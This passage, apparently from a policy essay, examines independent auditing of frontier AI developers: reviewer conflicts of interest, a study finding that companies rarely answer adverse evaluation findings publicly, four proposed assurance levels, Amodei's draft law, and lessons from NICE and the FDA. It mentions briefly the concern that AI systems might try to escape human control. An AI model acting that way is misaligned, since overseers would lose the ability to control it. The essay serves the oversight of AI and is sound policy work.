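A strict ban on social ties would exclude many of the people who can do this work. Frontier AI is a small field, concentrated in parts of a few cities, and its specialists often share offices and friends. The FDA's advice on GRAS panels suggests a more practical approach, which is to balance the team rather than disqualify everyone with such ties. A regulator could bar anyone who owns shares in the developer, recently worked there or has a close personal relationship with someone there, and add reviewers from fields such as nuclear safety or drug regulation. These reviewers would know less about AI, but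 they would know how companies present awkward evidence, and few would have social ties to the developer's staff.

Removing the company's power to end the reviewers' access would help more than policing friendships. The same six people on METR's team would be much more independent if a law gave them a fixed term, or let a regulator choose the team and bill the developer.

### What companies do with the findings

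Access does little good if nobody acts on the results. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026, looked at 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 1,120 findings in those reports, the researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks.

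Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the findings in the 86%. A measure such as a new safeguard counted as a response only if it was public and the company explicitly linked it to the finding, so a company that quietly fixed a fault would count as not having responded. If companies had quietly and properly dealt with half of those 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Outsiders can't tell how many were dealt with, which is a good argument for requiring companies to reply.

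At NICE, by contrast, Carroll and colleagues found that assessment groups' analyses clearly influenced 72% of the drafts. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the NICE study counted whole appraisals and the Belfer researchers counted single findings. But a NICE committee has to explain its decision in writing after reading the group's report, whereas most AI evaluators have no committee to report to.

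The Belfer researchers recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on sectors such as food, drugs and finance. If a reviewer found faults in how a developer elicited expert judgement, a regulator could give the developer 30 days to accept or dispute each one, and then publish both sides. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to reply to each of METR's criticisms of its staff survey.

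### Four levels of assurance

An "independent review" can mean anything from a week with a finished model to a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) showing how much a particular audit can establish.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | How a particular system performs, over a limited period and relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes, this was the best existing practice in January 2026 |
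| AAL-2 | How risky the company's wider practices are, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More of the same, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters, with continuous checks | Not yet |

Under this scheme, an auditor at AAL-1 might have to accept Anthropic's statement that no survey respondent thought the model met the threshold. At AAL-2, the auditor would want the questionnaire and the original answers. The auditor could rule out a second survey that the company had hidden only at AAL-4. A safety case could state the level next to each claim that rests on judgement, so that readers would know which of these checks an auditor had made.

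Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Under such a rule, an expert panel's estimate could expire when the company replaces the executives whose behaviour the panel was predicting.

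Several contributors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo, that would carry out such audits. The lead author's organisation, AVERI, promotes auditing. These ties don't make the scheme wrong, but companies and governments should also help set the levels.

Cotra objects more fundamentally to talk of auditing, because an auditor checks a company against a standard and no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. That gap matters less for an audit of expert judgement, because the methods for questioning experts are decades old. An auditor can check whether sixteen people received the same question and whether the company reported their answers accurately, even though no auditor can yet certify that a model is aligned.

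### Amodei's outline for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed turning several of these voluntary practices into law. Developers of frontier models would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer that had built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

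A legal duty to admit evaluators would answer Gyges's strongest point, provided that the developer couldn't choose them or end their stay. The 90-day waiting period would also give reviewers time they now lack. It would still be shorter than the four months in EFSA's hypothetical elicitation, so a regulator would need to have its roster, protocol and training ready before the period began. It would then have enough time to question a panel about one or two decisive claims, but not about every claim in a safety case.

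David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic already does some of what Amodei would make compulsory, and large companies can bear fixed costs more easily. Limiting the duties to the few developers at the frontier would answer much of the objection. The objection would be harder to answer if the companies also wrote the standards for their evaluators.

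### What NICE and the FDA have, and what they lack

The FDA's greatest advantage over an AI reviewer is that a company can't sell a new drug until the agency approves it. If the evidence is inadequate, the agency can withhold approval until it gets more, without having to prove that the drug is dangerous. It can halt a clinical trial that puts patients at unreasonable risk, and its inspectors can visit trial sites and copy their records. The EU's AI Office can demand that a company withdraw a model, but only after the model's release, and it has to justify the demand. US law doesn't require approval for frontier models, so no official can withhold it.

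NICE has much weaker legal powers than the FDA and can't force a drug company to submit anything. But if the company refuses, NICE normally makes no recommendation, and the NHS then doesn't have to pay for the drug. Companies answer the assessment group's questions because they want the sale. A government could gain similar influence over AI developers by buying only models whose safety cases come with a full record of any expert elicitation.

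Drug companies also pay both agencies fees for assessing a product, but a company can't choose who assesses it or make the payment depend on the result. This resembles the pooled funding that Anthropic said would be better than paying Accenture directly.

AI evaluators have some opportunities that drug reviewers usually lack. NICE's assessment group can rerun a drug company's economic model but not its trial, while an evaluator with access to an AI model can repeat a test hundreds of times in an afternoon and change the conditions each time. Evaluators can also work inside an AI company while it is still making its decisions, whereas NICE's group usually has to put its questions to the drug company rather than to the doctors on the panel.

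METR's team at Anthropic might be able to check the company's staff surveys in a way that no assessment group can. When Anthropic next surveys its staff about a model, the team could read the questions before they go out, then privately ask respondents what they had understood and whether the published summary matched their view. This would take a few days and no new technology, but it would require a written guarantee that staff could speak freely and that Anthropic would let METR publish how many disagreed with the summary.
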